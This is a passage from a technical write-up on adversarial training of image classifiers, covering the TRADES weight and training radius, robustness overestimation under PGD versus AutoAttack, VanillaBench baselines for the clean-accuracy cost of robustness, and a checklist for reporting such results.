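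That gap probably exaggerates the difference. Hou and Liu do not state the radius of the TRADES run, and their network scored only 3.31% at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues' network, with a weight of 0.1, had similar clean accuracy but scored 26.53% at nearly the same test radius, so Hou and Liu's run may have gone wrong.

Small weights can also make a network look more robust than it is. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) describes runs in which the network misleads attacks that follow its gradients. In one set of experiments, with three runs at each weight, the average accuracies (%) were:

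| Weight | Clean | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.73 | 28.80 | 4.82 |
| 3 | 58.60 | 28.49 | 22.86 |
| 6 | 55.72 | 29.40 | 24.40 |

Lowering the weight from 6 to 1 raises clean accuracy by seven points but removes almost all the robustness measured by AutoAttack. Testing with PGD alone does not reveal this loss.

The radius is therefore the better main setting, especially for small attacks, because it corresponds directly to the size of the attack. The weight is useful for finer adjustment, within a range such as 3 to 9. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) likewise treats the radius as the straightforward way to adjust its training method.

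Changing either setting requires a new training run. *MixedNUTS* (2024) avoids this by combining the outputs of a standard and a robust classifier, in proportions that the user can change after training. It reports a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than retraining TRADES with different weights. Every prediction requires running both networks, but size alone doesn't explain the gain, since a TRADES network enlarged to match did no better than the original.

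### How the baseline changes a published cost

A reader who sees only that a robust network has 87% clean accuracy can't tell how much accuracy was lost in making it robust. *VanillaBench* compares the robust models listed by RobustBench with several kinds of standard model. The table shows how many percentage points lower the robust models' clean accuracy is on average.

| Setting | Best standard model | Median standard model | Matched architecture | Exact matches only |
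|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the drop in clean accuracy is 7.6 points against a matched standard model and 12.0 points against the best standard model, which has an accuracy of 99.5%. The larger figure matters to a buyer who could use that model instead. But it also reflects differences in architecture and training data, so only the matched figure is a good measure of the effect of adversarial training itself.

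Even the matched figures are approximate. For 94 of the 184 matched models, *VanillaBench* had no standard accuracy for the exact architecture and used a related one. For example, the substitute for the large WideResNet-70-16 has a standard accuracy of 95.34%, lower than the 96.00% listed for the smaller WideResNet-28-10. Such substitutions probably make the accuracy loss from robust training look too small. The most robust L2 model, a WideResNet-70-16 with 95.51% clean accuracy, appears slightly more accurate than a standard network, but this is weak evidence that robust training didn't reduce its accuracy.

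Shortfalls also vary widely around their average. Among exact matches at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they ranged from 2.2 to 15.8 points, whereas *VanillaBench* gives a range of 4.8 to 7.8 for such models in a figure caption.

An exact match of architecture still leaves the training recipe uncontrolled. Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 has 84.07% clean accuracy, and its apparent cost depends heavily on the standard network beside it:

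| Baseline | Clean accuracy (%) | Apparent cost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sridhar and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 | 85.58 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-18 in *VanillaBench* | 93.02 | 9.0 |
| Hou and Liu's standard ResNet-18 | 95.09 | 11.0 |
| Best standard model in *VanillaBench* | 99.50 | 15.4 |

Only the third row keeps the architecture and recipe fixed. An earlier version of *VanillaBench* had a wrong baseline for the ResNet-18, which made one robust model look 21 points better than its standard counterpart.

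Extra training data can hide the loss of clean accuracy in the same way. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 used extra images. Gowal and colleagues' PGD-trained WideResNet-28-10 scored 11.2 points below the 96.00% baseline without extra images and 5.1 points below it with them, at the same radius. A fair baseline for the second network would be a standard network trained on the same extra images.

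### What a report should state

A report of clean cost should give:

- the norm, the training and test radii, the pixel scale and the image size;
- the training loss with any penalty weight, and the number and size of the attack steps;
- the clean accuracy of a standard network with the same architecture, data and recipe;
- robust accuracy under AutoAttack, or an attack at least as strong, at several test radii;
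- the number of runs, their spread, and the data used to choose the radius and the checkpoint.

Testing at several radii is necessary because rankings change with the radius. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) says that conclusions drawn from a single radius are misleading.

Some warning signs are visible in the published numbers:

- The standard network is weak. On CIFAR-10, a standard ResNet-18 well below 95% makes any cost look small.
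- The robust network had extra data or a larger architecture than its baseline.
- Clean accuracy stops falling, or rises, as the training radius grows, which can mean that training failed.
- Runs with the same settings differ widely. When one of the one-step methods tested by Teymourian and colleagues collapsed at 16/255, the standard deviation of its clean accuracy was 3.7 points, compared with 0.2 at 8/255.
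- PGD accuracy is far above AutoAttack accuracy, or the report gives only PGD.
- The best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy come from different networks or different settings of one network.
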